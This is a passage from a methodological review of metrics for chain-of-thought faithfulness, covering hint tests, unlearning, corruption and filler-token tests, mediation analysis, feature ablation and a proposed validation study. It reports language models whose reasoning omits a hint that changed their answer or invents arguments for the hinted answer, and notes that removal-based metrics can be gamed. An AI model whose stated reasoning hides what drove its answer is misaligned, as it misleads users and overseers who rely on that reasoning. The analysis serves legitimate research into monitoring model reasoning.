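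Mittal and Arike know which step is faulty in the first set with more certainty than any panel of specialists could offer. But they know this only about the text. No model used the altered step to reach its answer, and nobody established that the original steps reflected how a model solved the problem. Mittal and Arike define faithfulness here as valid and complete reasoning, and they say explicitly that Shen and colleagues instead use the word to mean a match with the model's internal computation. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, an explanation that accurately reports a model's illogical step is faithful, even though these judges ought to flag it as faulty.

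Passing this test is therefore a sensible minimum requirement for a judge, because one that cannot find a reversed inequality in a page of algebra is unlikely to detect subtler signs of invented reasoning. But a judge could get a perfect score without being able to tell how a model produced its answer.

### Two models expected to differ

Groups of explanations can also come from two different models. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) checked several new metrics against a hint test. They ran Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on difficult science questions with hints and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four language-model judges then decided whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that 89.4 per cent of Qwen's chains did so, compared with 54.3 per cent of DeepSeek's, so a valid metric should rate Qwen's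 chains as more faithful.

The metrics are based on the idea that information relevant to the answer should pass from the prompt to the answer through the chain of thought rather than directly. One measures how uncertain an outside model remains about the answer after reading only the chain. Two use gradients to measure what share of the answer's sensitivity comes from the prompt and what share from the chain. A fourth, KL-Nec, blocks the model's access to the chain while it answers and measures how far its answer probabilities shift. A larger shift should mean the chain was more necessary.

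The uncertainty metric and both gradient metrics ranked Qwen first. KL-Nec also showed a significant difference between the models, but in the wrong direction, with DeepSeek's answers depending more on the chain. Jia and colleagues concluded that KL-Nec is biased and made the gradient metrics their main measures.

That conclusion relies heavily on a single comparison. Each metric had only two possible orders to choose from, so a metric with no validity would be right half the time. The two gradient metrics' successes are also not independent, because both metrics are shares of the same total, and when the prompt's share falls, the chain's share will usually rise. The statistical tests show that the two models differ on each metric, but the models also differ in size, in training and probably in how much they write. Length could affect the chain's share, which adds up the gradients of all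 the chain's tokens.

KL-Nec's reversal might not be a fault. The hint remains in the prompt when the experimenter blocks the chain, so a model that wrote "the hint says B, so I will answer B" can still answer B. It then gets a low KL-Nec score even though it acknowledged the hint. KL-Nec tests whether the model needs the written text, but the known groups here were defined by whether the model acknowledges an influence, which is a different specification of faithfulness. If this explanation is right, KL-Nec should no longer favour DeepSeek on questions where the prompt contains no shortcut to the answer.

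Like other hint tests, this design establishes only part of the model's actual process. Judges who read the text determine the rest of the ranking, so any habit that makes one model's acknowledgements of the hint easier to recognise would also affect the ranking.

### Answers that reveal the route

The benchmark of edited copies keeps the answer the same and varies the reason for it. The opposite design makes each way of reaching an answer give a different result, so researchers can tell from the result which one the model used. Suppose a prompt includes a table with an invented population for a town and asks for twice the town's population. If the model answers with twice the invented figure, it almost certainly used the table. If it answers with twice the real figure, it used what it learned in training. An explanation that cites the table in the second case is unfaithful, and researchers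 can establish this without a judge interpreting its tone.

Such tasks show something about the process, but only the part that affects the answer. The doubling could have happened in many ways with the same output. The tasks must also be somewhat artificial, since ordinary questions are not written so that each mistake produces a different number. A metric that passed would still need testing on the kinds of questions for which people want explanations.

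### Controls that should score zero

A known group can also consist of material that cannot be the model's reason. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested the unlearning metric for parametric faithfulness this way, by making models unlearn, instead of reasoning steps, irrelevant knowledge or text with its words shuffled. A metric that measured only faithfulness would have scored both near zero, but both received substantial scores.

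Part of a high score can therefore come from the unlearning itself, whatever the chain contained. The controls also helped explain why scores varied so much with model size and chain length. Tutek and colleagues had checked that unlearning left the answers to other questions almost unchanged, but a model can pass that check and still easily change its answer to the question being tested. Comparing each chain's score with that of an irrelevant text of the same length would better show how much the reasoning mattered.

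## Tests that alter or retrain the model

The unlearning metric's response to irrelevant text would be less worrying if its scores agreed with those of very different metrics. Contextual metrics change the model's input, not the model itself, so their agreement with the unlearning metric would be stronger evidence of validity than their agreement with each other.

### How the unlearning metric works

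To compute the unlearning metric, Tutek and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to forget one sentence of its reasoning, then check whether the copy still gives the same answer. They train the copy for five rounds to make the sentence's content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, less probable. They change only the part of each layer where earlier research found that models store facts, and they add a penalty to keep the copy's predictions on four sentences from other reasoning chains close to the original model's. They use a fresh copy for each sentence.

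The training minimises a single quantity, which Sun and colleagues write out in full:

(2 ÷ β) × log(1 + (p_new ÷ p_old)^β) + change in predictions on the other sentences

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original model and the copy give to the target words, and β is 0.1. The first term shrinks as p_new falls, and it changes the copy less as the words become less probable, which limits the damage. The restriction to content words is also meant to limit damage, because in earlier trials, unlearning whole sentences often stopped the copies from writing out any reasoning.

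The copy answers without a chain of thought, so the test is informative about the chain only if the model reaches its answer the same way with and without one. Tutek and colleagues keep only questions where the two answers match, which makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Tutek and colleagues compared unlearning with the adding-mistakes test on four models and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations, and they suggest that contextual metrics may underestimate faithfulness. The difference may also arise because retraining is more disruptive than editing a sentence. Whether the two rates rise and fall together matters more for validity. The correlation across the 16 published pairs of rates is 0.41, but it drops to 0.03 without the smallest Llama model, which scored high on both tests. These are rates for whole datasets, so the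 metrics could still agree about individual chains.

The more strongly unlearning suppressed the sentences, the more often the answer changed, with an average correlation of 0.935. Tutek and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the chains were generally faithful. But the same pattern would appear if any strong retraining tended to change a model's answers, and the high scores for irrelevant text make this a serious possibility. The strength of suppression does not explain the differences between models, however. On hard science questions, unlearning cut the probability of Mistral's sentences by 72 per cent and changed the answer for 40 per cent of its chains. For the smallest Llama model, it cut the probability by only 31 per cent but changed the answer for 64 per cent of the chains.

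People also rated how well individual sentences supported the model's answer. These ratings correlated only 0.15 with the unlearning scores, or 0.27 after excluding sentences whose unlearning made the original answer more probable. The low correlations are mildly encouraging for discriminant validity, but this is an easy test to pass because the ratings and the scores measure different traits with different methods.

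### Chains that fail the hint test and pass other tests

Zaman and Srivastava, who also built the benchmark of edited models, take chains of thought that failed a hint test and score them with other metrics in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* The hints were a professor's opinion, a metadata tag, or black squares marking the suggested answer. When a hint changed a small model's answer, the chain of thought contained no acknowledgement of the hint in roughly 80 per cent of cases or more, across all hint types and question sets.

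The paper reports the results for each hint and question set separately. Added together, they give the following totals:

| Model | Chains that failed the hint test | Passed filler tokens | Passed unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 4,570 | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 745 | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama 3, 8B | 2,503 | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
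| Llama 3.3, 70B | 890 | 32 of 890 (4%) | Not tested |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 593 | 151 of 587 (26%) | Not tested |

The claim that over half of these chains are faithful by another metric therefore depends mainly on unlearning and the two small Llama models. For the 8B model, the evidence is 122 chains, about 5 per cent of those that failed the hint test. When given a hint, this model often wrote an empty chain or one that neither metric could use.

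The unlearning test may also be too easy to pass. A chain passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so each sentence adds a chance of passing by accident. The chains that Tutek and colleagues studied had about five sentences. When Zaman and Srivastava tuned the procedure for Gemma, they allowed it to change up to 5 per cent of the answers to other questions. If unlearning a sentence also had a 5 per cent chance of accidentally changing the answer being tested, a five-sentence chain would pass by accident 23 per cent of the time, close to Gemma's pass rate of 26 per cent. The accidental rate could be higher, because a hint had just changed these answers and they may have been easy to change again. It would have to be much higher to explain the Llama models' pass rates of 76 and 77 per cent.

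The comparison also leaves out the chains that passed the hint test. The two metrics would be unrelated if 76 per cent of those chains also passed unlearning, and would partly agree if nearly all of them did. Some disagreement is unsurprising in either case, because hint tests, filler tokens and unlearning test different claims about the chain.

### Drawing more samples

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many chains leave out the hint because an explanation has limited room. If so, a model that writes more chains should eventually mention it. They generated 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one chain in k would acknowledge the hint:

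faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains that ended in the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledged the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n.

With the professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma reached about 90 per cent at 16 chains, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50 per cent. With metadata tags or black squares, extra chains made little difference for most models. Zaman and Srivastava think this difference between hints counts against a rival explanation, that a model is only occasionally faithful, by chance, and a larger sample is more likely to include those cases. If that were true, they would expect similar increases for every type of hint.

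Repeated sampling alone would produce the same contrast. In the single-chain test, Gemma acknowledged the professor about 18 per cent of the time and the metadata tag about 0.5 per cent. If every new chain had the same independent chance, at least one of 16 chains would acknowledge the professor 96 per cent of the time and the tag 8 per cent of the time. The professor's curve would climb steeply and the tag's would look almost flat, whether the omissions came from lack of room or from something worse.

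The judge's errors also accumulate across chains. On annotated examples, it wrongly marked about one in nine chains without an acknowledgement as having one. At that rate, 16 such chains would produce at least one false positive 85 per cent of the time. The judge cannot have erred this often on metadata tags, where it detected hardly any acknowledgements, but its errors could account for part of the rise with professor hints.

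### Influence through the reasoning text

A hint that the chain never mentions may still affect the answer by changing what the model writes. Causal mediation analysis divides the hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the chain. Write p(question, chain) for the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(plain question, original chain)

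indirect effect = p(plain question, chain written after the hint) − p(plain question, original chain)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the plain question and the original chain. Adding the hint but keeping that chain raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Using the plain question with the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35.

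Zaman and Srivastava applied this method to chains of thought that did not mention the hint. With professor hints, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Direct effects were generally larger with metadata tags, and indirect effects were generally larger with black squares. Qwen 3 was an exception, since the chains it wrote after seeing a metadata tag made the hinted answer less probable.

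These results are good evidence that the text influenced the answer, but weaker evidence that it was an honest account of the model's reasons. If a model sees the professor's opinion and invents an argument for B, inserting that argument into a fresh prompt will probably make B more likely. The argument then has a real indirect effect, but a reader still won't learn from it why the model argued for B.

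### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava distinguish an incomplete explanation, which leaves out something that influenced the answer, from an unfaithful one, which misrepresents how the model reached it. A few sentences cannot report everything that happens inside a large network, so every chain of thought is incomplete. On this view, a hint test counts an omission as a misrepresentation. A model may also reach an answer by several routes and describe only one. The sampling experiment cannot distinguish this case from one in which the explanation had no room to mention every influence.

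A defender of hint tests can reply that the omission is serious, because the hint probably made the model switch its answer to B. A chain of thought that presents a piece of chemistry as sufficient reason for B implies that the model would have chosen B without the hint, but the experimenter has just seen it choose something else. A lender's notice would be misleading in the same way if it listed three minor factors and left out the one that caused the refusal, even if every listed factor was real.

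Readers also use explanations to discover influences they did not already suspect. They normally see only one chain of thought, so it helps them little if one of 15 others might have disclosed the influence. Filler-token tests and mediation analysis cannot replace a hint test for this purpose, because a persuasive explanation that conceals the influence can pass both.

The reply assumes that the chain claims to give the decisive reasons. If the chain only records some of the working, leaving out the professor does not contradict it. A hint may also have settled a close decision in which the stated reasons had most of the influence. Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that missing hint words do not by themselves prove unfaithfulness. But they also suggest that most claims of widespread unfaithfulness come from reading too much into hint tests, and their other metrics are too weak to establish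 this. Scorers could make progress by separating chains that merely omit the hint from those that claim to have reached the answer independently.

### Training on one metric and measuring the others

A correlation between metrics on a fixed set of chains may only reflect which questions are hard. Sun and colleagues instead changed the chains, using a procedure they call FaithMATE. They sampled 40 chains for each question, scored them on one metric and picked the best and the worst. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst, and measured the result on every metric. Scores on every valid metric should improve if training makes the chains more faithful, whereas scores on the other metrics should not change if training only exploits a quirk of the metric used to pick the chains.

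The experiment covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two question sets, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic). The six metrics were unlearning, the four corruption tests and CC-SHAP, which was too slow to use for training.

| Trained on | Measured on | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A corruption test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | The five contextual metrics, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
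| Unlearning | The five contextual metrics, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
| A corruption test | CC-SHAP | 42 of 48 |
| A corruption test | The other corruption tests, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| A corruption test | The other corruption tests, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that training on unlearning brings more consistent gains. This conclusion depends on excluding one Llama model from the LogiQA count, which they did because it performed exceptionally badly on the contextual metrics. With that model included, the LogiQA count is 24 of 30, and training on unlearning improved contextual metrics in 48 of 60 cases overall (80 per cent). The rate in the other direction was 83 per cent, so there is no clear asymmetry.

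Training on one corruption test improved another only 67 per cent of the time, less often than it improved unlearning or CC-SHAP. This is surprising because all four corruption tests alter the reasoning text and record the probability of the same answer, so shared method variance should make their scores rise and fall together. Sun and colleagues infer that the contextual metrics capture related but distinct properties.

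### The paraphrasing score

Paraphrasing complicates that inference because it is the only corruption test that gives a higher score when the answer stays the same. A model that becomes more sensitive to its reasoning text should score higher on those three tests and lower on paraphrasing, in which case the shared readout would make the scores diverge.

The direction of the paraphrasing score is also unclear. Sun and colleagues print the same formula for all four tests, the answer's probability before the change minus its probability after. Applied to paraphrasing, it would give the highest scores to chains whose answers lost the most probability after rewording. But the untrained models' average scores are all negative, as low as −0.16, and Sun and colleagues treat zero as the ideal in a later table. Under the printed formula, these averages would mean that rewording usually made the model's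 own answer more probable, which would be odd. They probably reversed the sign in practice, as Zaman and Srivastava did in their benchmark.

The counts of improvements are fairly reliable whichever sign is used, because a small rise from a negative average brings it closer to zero. The training is less reliable, because the sign determines which chain counts as best. Even with the sign reversed, the chain whose answer gains most from rewording scores highest, rather than the one whose answer changes least.

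Breaking the totals down by pair shows how much depends on paraphrasing. Each pair has 24 combinations, with training in either direction.

| Pair of corruption tests | Combinations that improved, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Early answering and filler tokens | 20 |
| Early answering and paraphrasing | 17 |
| Filler tokens and paraphrasing | 17 |
| Early answering and adding mistakes | 16 |
| Filler tokens and adding mistakes | 15 |
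| Adding mistakes and paraphrasing | 11 |

With paraphrasing excluded, training on one test improved the score on another in 25 of 36 cases on OpenBookQA and 26 of 36 on LogiQA, or 71 per cent overall. Paraphrasing's opposite scoring therefore explains only a little of the weak transfer between tests. Training on a corruption test improved the score on that same test in only 43 of 48 cases, or 90 per cent, which sets a practical ceiling for transfer. Early answering and filler tokens, which both remove text, come close to that ceiling.

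The adding-mistakes test fits less well with the other tests, and gains on it sometimes look like a quirk of the test. On a question about plant growth, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.99 after training, although in both the old and new chains the model checked the same four options against the same fact and chose the same answer. The test replaces a single word with its opposite, so the jump may have depended on which word the helper model picked. Sun and colleagues found eight chains with large gains on this test alone, and in all eight the model had mainly cut redundant text.

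Another experiment suggests that the three tests that reward a changed answer have more in common than the counts indicate. Sun and colleagues merged a model trained on early answering with one trained on filler tokens by adding together the parameter changes from their training. For all three base models, the merged version scored higher than the original on early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes, and its paraphrasing score moved further from zero. Llama's adding-mistakes score more than doubled, from 0.10 to 0.23, although neither of the models merged had been trained on that test. Increased sensitivity to the reasoning text would produce all of these changes.

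### What transfer shows

Transfer is evidence of a shared cause, but that cause need not be faithfulness. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose after every training run, by 6 to 8 percentage points on average, so the models may have become better at the task. An answer's probability can also fall further from 0.9 than from 0.6, so greater confidence alone could raise the scores on three of the four corruption tests.

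Greater confidence is a poor explanation for the gains on unlearning, since it should make an answer harder to overturn. The 40 improvements out of 48 are therefore the most persuasive result in the study, but they are small. On OpenBookQA, the average share of sentences whose unlearning changed the answer rose by 0.040 after training on filler tokens, 0.010 after training on adding mistakes, and 0.048 after training on unlearning itself. The counts also treat a gain of 0.0001 as an improvement.

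Sun and colleagues offer another explanation for the transfer from unlearning, which is that about 95 per cent of the chains with the best unlearning scores were also contextually faithful. They count a chain as contextually faithful if its score is above zero. On LogiQA, the untrained models already averaged about 0.7 on early answering and filler tokens, so almost any selection of chains would meet this standard. Training each model on randomly chosen chains would be a useful control. If unlearning scores still rose in about 40 of 48 cases, the transfer would not be evidence about faithfulness.

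### Removing internal features

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervene on the model's hidden states rather than its stored knowledge. They run the model once with a chain of thought and once without, and use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that are active in both runs just before the model answers. They then remove those features from the run without a chain of thought. Their score is the resulting fall in the answer's probability.

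Wang and colleagues compared this score with older metrics on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one dataset, LogiQA. Its rank correlations were about 0.10 with the contextual metrics, 0.25 with unlearning and 0.30 with a metric that compares the model's internal circuits with its written reasoning. Higher scores on the circuit metric mean the reasoning is *less* faithful, and Wang and colleagues do not mention reversing those scores. If they used the raw scores, the 0.30 correlation indicates that the two metrics disagree.

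One would expect the higher correlation with unlearning if metrics that alter the model have something in common. Part of the correlation may come from a shared method, because both metrics record the answer without a chain of thought. The estimate is also imprecise, because the published standard deviation and confidence interval for the unlearning scores imply a sample of about 100 questions. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.43.

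Llama and LogiQA were also an unlucky choice of model and dataset. Some of the shared features were active on more than 90 per cent of the questions, so they probably reflect the multiple-choice format rather than the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues removed only the other shared features, 30 per cent of the effect remained for Llama on LogiQA, whereas all of it remained for the Qwen models. Repeating the comparison on a Qwen model would be a fairer test.

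Wang and colleagues say that weak correlations are expected because the metrics measure different dimensions, and they treat the weak correlations as confirmation that the new score adds information. But random noise would also correlate weakly with the other metrics, so they would also need to show that the new score correlates with another measure of the dimension it is meant to capture.

### Forcing the answer to depend on the text

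In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train models to rely on their reasoning text. Some training examples pair a question with reasoning that supports a different answer, and the model learns to follow the reasoning. Others add a misleading cue to the question or delete the question, and the model learns to keep the answer that the reasoning supports. When the trained model writes its answer, a mask prevents it from attending directly to the question.

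They report an average relative improvement of 37 per cent in overall faithfulness over the strongest alternatives. The four metrics behind this figure are filler tokens, early answering, a test that replaces the chain with a chain for another answer, and a test that changes the question but keeps the chain. All four test whether the answer depends on the chain rather than the question, which is what the training and the mask enforce. Their joint improvement shows that the intervention worked, but not that the metrics measure anything beyond this dependence. The mask could be more useful for validating metrics. It changes how far the answer can depend directly on the question, so a researcher could turn it on and off and check whether a metric of dependence changes too.

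*CASE* defines a chain of thought as faithful if the question affects the answer only through the chain. A chain that relies on a hint without mentioning it would fail a hint test, but it is faithful by this definition if the hint affects the answer only through the chain.

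## Designing a full validation study for a faithfulness metric

A single study can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, because this question is narrower than whether the reasoning is faithful. Suppose a researcher has a metric that corrupts a chain of thought one step at a time and records the effect on the answer, and claims that the score measures how much the chain determines the answer.

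### Writing the specification

Shanklin and colleagues describe attribution metrics by their comparisons, assessment rule and aggregation rule. The same three parts, plus the claim itself, describe the corruption score:

| Part | Choice for the corruption score |
|---|---|
| Claim | The content of the reasoning steps fixes the answer that the model gives |
| Comparisons | For each step in turn, a copy of the chain in which that step is wrong and the later steps follow from the error |
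| Assessment | How far the copy raises the probability of its own new conclusion |
| Aggregation | The average over steps |

Most corruption tests instead record how far the probability of the original answer falls. If the altered chain leads to answer C but the model switches to D, the corruption has probably just disrupted the model's reasoning, yet this measure would count the change as dependence on the chain. The claim deliberately does not cover whether the chain mentions every influence on the answer.

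The researcher must also decide whether a closing line such as "The answer is 24" belongs to the chain. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave small models worked solutions to school mathematics problems and corrupted the last third of each solution. With Qwen 2.5-3B, this lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points if the solution ended with an answer line, but by only 4 points once Garcia had removed the line. Another experiment on the same model varied the reasoning and the answer line separately:

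| Accuracy | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | 100% | 40% |
| **Wrong reasoning** | 95% | 2% |

Garcia emphasises that the reasoning makes a difference of only 5 points when the answer line is correct. But when the line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points, so the model was using the steps. A score that included the answer line would still mostly measure copying, so the specification should exclude that line.

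### What else the score might measure

A rival trait is anything other than dependence that could produce the same scores. Answer correctness is the most worrying because it mathematically constrains dependence scores. If a model answers 96 per cent of questions correctly both with and without a chain, the two sets of answers must agree on at least 92 per cent of questions, whatever the chains contain.

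Lanham and colleagues used this rate of agreement as a less compute-intensive substitute for their corruption tests. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, computed it for three families of open models and found a squared correlation with accuracy of only 0.025. But some weak models gave the same answer both times merely because they tended to pick one letter. Bentham and colleagues therefore divided the rate by how often a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. The squared correlation rose to 0.74, with more accurate models appearing less faithful.

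The adjustment probably contributed to this result. With four options, a model that always knows the answer picks the same letter after only a quarter of shuffles, so the adjustment multiplies its unfaithfulness score by four, while the score of a model that always picks A doesn't change. Correcting a metric for one rival trait can therefore make it sensitive to another.

Text length could matter because corrupting a filler sentence doesn't change the conclusion, so padding lowers the average. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found a clear length effect when trying to detect the chains that Shen and colleagues' specialists had labelled unfaithful. Among correct answers, the number of unsupported steps did better than chance but the proportion did not, so the count was mostly measuring length.

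One rival explanation for a metric's score is the model's initial confidence, because a probability can change more from some starting values than from others. Another is plausibility, since a model may follow an altered step because it is well written. The altered text may also be so unlike the model's training data that it changes the answer regardless of its content.

### Crossing traits with methods

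The researcher then measures each trait in three ways: by editing text and recording probabilities, by intervening inside the model and counting changed or correct answers, and by asking a language-model judge.

| Trait | Edit the text | Intervene in the model | Ask a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dependence** | The corruption score | Block attention to the steps and count changed answers | Ask how far the answer relies on the steps |
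| **Sensitivity to unusual inputs** | Garble an irrelevant passage of the same length and record the shift in the answer's probability | Block attention to that passage and count changed answers | Empty |
| **Answer correctness** | Reword the question and average the probability of the right answer | Make small random changes to the parameters and count right answers | Ask whether the answer is right, without the answer key |
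| **Confidence** | Reword the question and average the probability of the original answer | Make the same random changes and count how often the answer survives | Ask how likely the model is to repeat its answer |
| **Plausibility** | Corrupt the steps and record how far a second model's confidence in the chain falls | Empty | Ask how convincing the chain is |

Length needs no second method, because anyone can count words. The researcher correlates the count with the other 13 measures.

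Two cells are empty because no sensible measure fits them. A judge can rate how odd a text looks, but not how strongly another model reacts to it. Changes inside the model that wrote the chain don't measure how convincing the chain is to others. These gaps matter little as long as the corruption score's column is full, because the hardest test compares the score with other traits measured by editing text. Li and colleagues' matrix for concepts lacked those comparisons.

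A different analysis is possible when most cells are empty. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks that were not designed as a matrix. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. A shared format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for a shared concept. When they divided formats only into judge-scored and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for a shared format and −0.058 for a shared concept.

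These concept labels are broad, so two valid benchmarks could share a label and measure different things. The result is still a good reason not to validate one judge's faithfulness scores mainly against another's.

### Predictions that could fail

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that no principled cutoff separates acceptable correlations from unacceptable ones. The researcher should therefore mostly compare correlations with one another, and write down the predictions before collecting any scores.

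| Comparison | Expected if the claim is right | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption score with the attention-blocking measure of dependence | Clearly positive | Near zero or negative, although both are reliable |
| Corruption score with the response to garbled irrelevant text | Lower than the first correlation | As high or higher |
| Corruption score with correctness and with confidence, on questions of similar difficulty | Lower than the first correlation | As high or higher |
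| Corruption score when a mask hides the question while the model answers | Rises | Stays the same |
| Answers that gain probability after corruption | Mainly the altered chain's conclusion | Other answers gain as much |

A failure in the second or third row would mean that the score measures something else at least as well as it measures dependence. That would be enough to refute the claim as stated, although the score could still contain some information about dependence.

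Desai and colleagues summarise this kind of comparison in one number, a benchmark's average correlation with measures of a rival concept minus its average correlation with measures of its own concept. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, the average correlation was 0.15 higher with measures of reasoning than with measures of social bias (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

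They ignore the sign of every correlation. This makes sense for a rival trait, because a strong negative correlation also indicates overlap, but it is a mistake for the claimed trait, because two dependence scores that ranked chains in opposite orders would count as agreeing.

### Checking reliability first

Before testing any of these predictions, the researcher needs to know how repeatable each score is. One check is to corrupt every chain twice, with independently written errors, and correlate the two sets of scores. Random error, as Xiao and colleagues point out, also limits how strongly two measures can correlate. If the corruption score has a reliability of 0.5 and the attention-blocking measure 0.8, the limit is √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.63. Averaging over several corruptions helps. If a single corruption has reliability r, the average of k of them has

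reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Using four corruptions per step would raise a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8. If the scores then had a standard deviation of 0.20, the typical error in one score would be 0.20 × √(1 − 0.8), or 0.09. The typical error in the difference between two scores would be 0.13, so a gap of 0.10 would be too small to rank two chains.

Xiao and colleagues calculated reliability for averages over each model's outputs, and most of the metrics they tested did well. The same metric could be much noisier on single outputs, so a researcher who wants to score single chains should check reliability on single chains. The researcher should also try different kinds of error, such as wrong numbers and false premises, and treat each kind as a separate indicator in the sense of Marsh and colleagues.

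### Across chains or across models

The researcher can correlate scores across individual chains from one model, or average each model's scores and correlate across models. These analyses can give opposite answers. In this invented example, two metrics score two chains from each of three models:

| | First chain (metric 1, metric 2) | Second chain (metric 1, metric 2) | Model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
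| Model A | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 |

The correlation is 1 across the model averages and −1 within every model. Pooling all six chains gives 0.45, which describes neither relationship.

A developer choosing between models needs the correlation across models, while a user deciding whether to trust one chain needs the correlation within a model. The claim made for the corruption score is about individual chains, so the study should test the within-model correlation. General ability is an additional possible explanation for correlations across models, since it affects scores on many kinds of tests. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove its effect.

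### Holding difficulty fixed

Even chains from the same model answer questions of varying difficulty. Angdembay and colleagues examined a step-removal score, which deletes each step and averages the change in the answer's probability. They measured how often the score ranked a chain labelled faithful above one labelled unfaithful, where guessing would give 0.5. On 633 chains from two models, the result was 0.349. Labelling every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful gave 0.696.

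The average step-removal scores show where the problem lies:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| **Wrong answer** | 0.371 | 0.397 |

Faithful chains with correct answers scored lowest. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing. If so, the score may correctly show that the answer did not depend on that step, yet still be a poor measure of what the specialists meant by faithfulness. Among wrong answers alone, the score was no better or worse than guessing, which is not visible in the overall figure.

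For the corruption score, the researcher could have the model answer each question 20 times without a chain of thought, group the questions by how accurately it answers them, and calculate the correlations within each group. The researcher should also report the unadjusted correlations, since a model may really rely more on its reasoning when a question is hard.

Garcia advises against interpreting corruption results unless the chain clearly improves accuracy over the question alone. This is sound advice for finding out which steps matter, but a validation study should keep some questions that the model can answer without the chain. A valid dependence score should often be low on these questions, and leaving them out would narrow the range of scores and weaken the correlations.

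### How many chains

The table below gives the approximate 95 per cent confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 for different numbers of independent cases. Its first row has as many cases as Young had models.

| Independent cases | Confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The main predictions concern differences between correlations, which take more data to detect. The study would need about 270 independent chains for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.3, if we treat the two estimates as independent.

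Chains about the same question or subject are not independent, however. Angdembay and colleagues' interval for the step-removal result was 0.084 wide when they resampled single chains, but 0.153 wide when they resampled whole combinations of model and subject. The wider interval is equivalent to losing about 70 per cent of the sample. With the same degree of clustering, the validation study would need about 900 chains instead of 270. Studies that compare models have the same problem because related models tend to score alike, so Desai and colleagues resample whole model families.

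### Ties and pass-or-fail scores

Pass-or-fail scores, such as the filler-tokens score in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make correlations harder to interpret. If one such metric passes 10 per cent of chains and another passes 50 per cent, their correlation cannot exceed 0.33, even if every chain that passes the first also passes the second.

Turning graded scores into passes and fails also discards information. Two normally distributed scores that correlate at 0.5 will correlate at only 0.33 if the researcher splits each at its median. It is better to keep the probabilities, or to sample 20 answers after each corruption and record the share that change. If many chains still tie, the researcher should report how many and use a rank correlation that allows for ties.

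Significance tests on pass rates can miss disagreement between scorers. Young used McNemar's test, which checks whether two scorers pass the same share of chains. Two scorers that each passed half the chains but disagreed on every one would show no difference on this test.

### Agreement caused by unusual inputs

Removing steps or replacing them with dots produces text unlike most of what the model saw in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that scores computed on such inputs partly reflect the model's prior leanings and the random seed, rather than the loss of information the model relied on.

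The early answering and filler token tests could agree only because both disrupt the model. Such agreement would reflect shared method variance. A third deletion metric that also disrupts the model would seem to confirm the result.

Garcia's experiments show how large such a disruption can be. When the sentence "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." replaced the answer line, Phi-3-mini got 41 per cent of the questions right and reversed the sign of 58 of its 100 answers. When the replacement was "The calculation above gives the result.", it got 90 per cent right with the same reasoning steps. With Qwen 2.5-7B, the first sentence lowered accuracy so much that corrupting the end of the solution *raised* it, from 6 to 16 per cent. Any metrics that used the same replacement sentence would share this effect.

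A developer could also exploit the weakness deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that removal-based metrics are easy to optimise when the masked texts fall outside the training data. Some researchers have proposed including randomly masked texts in training, but this produces a different model, whose scores may not apply to the original.

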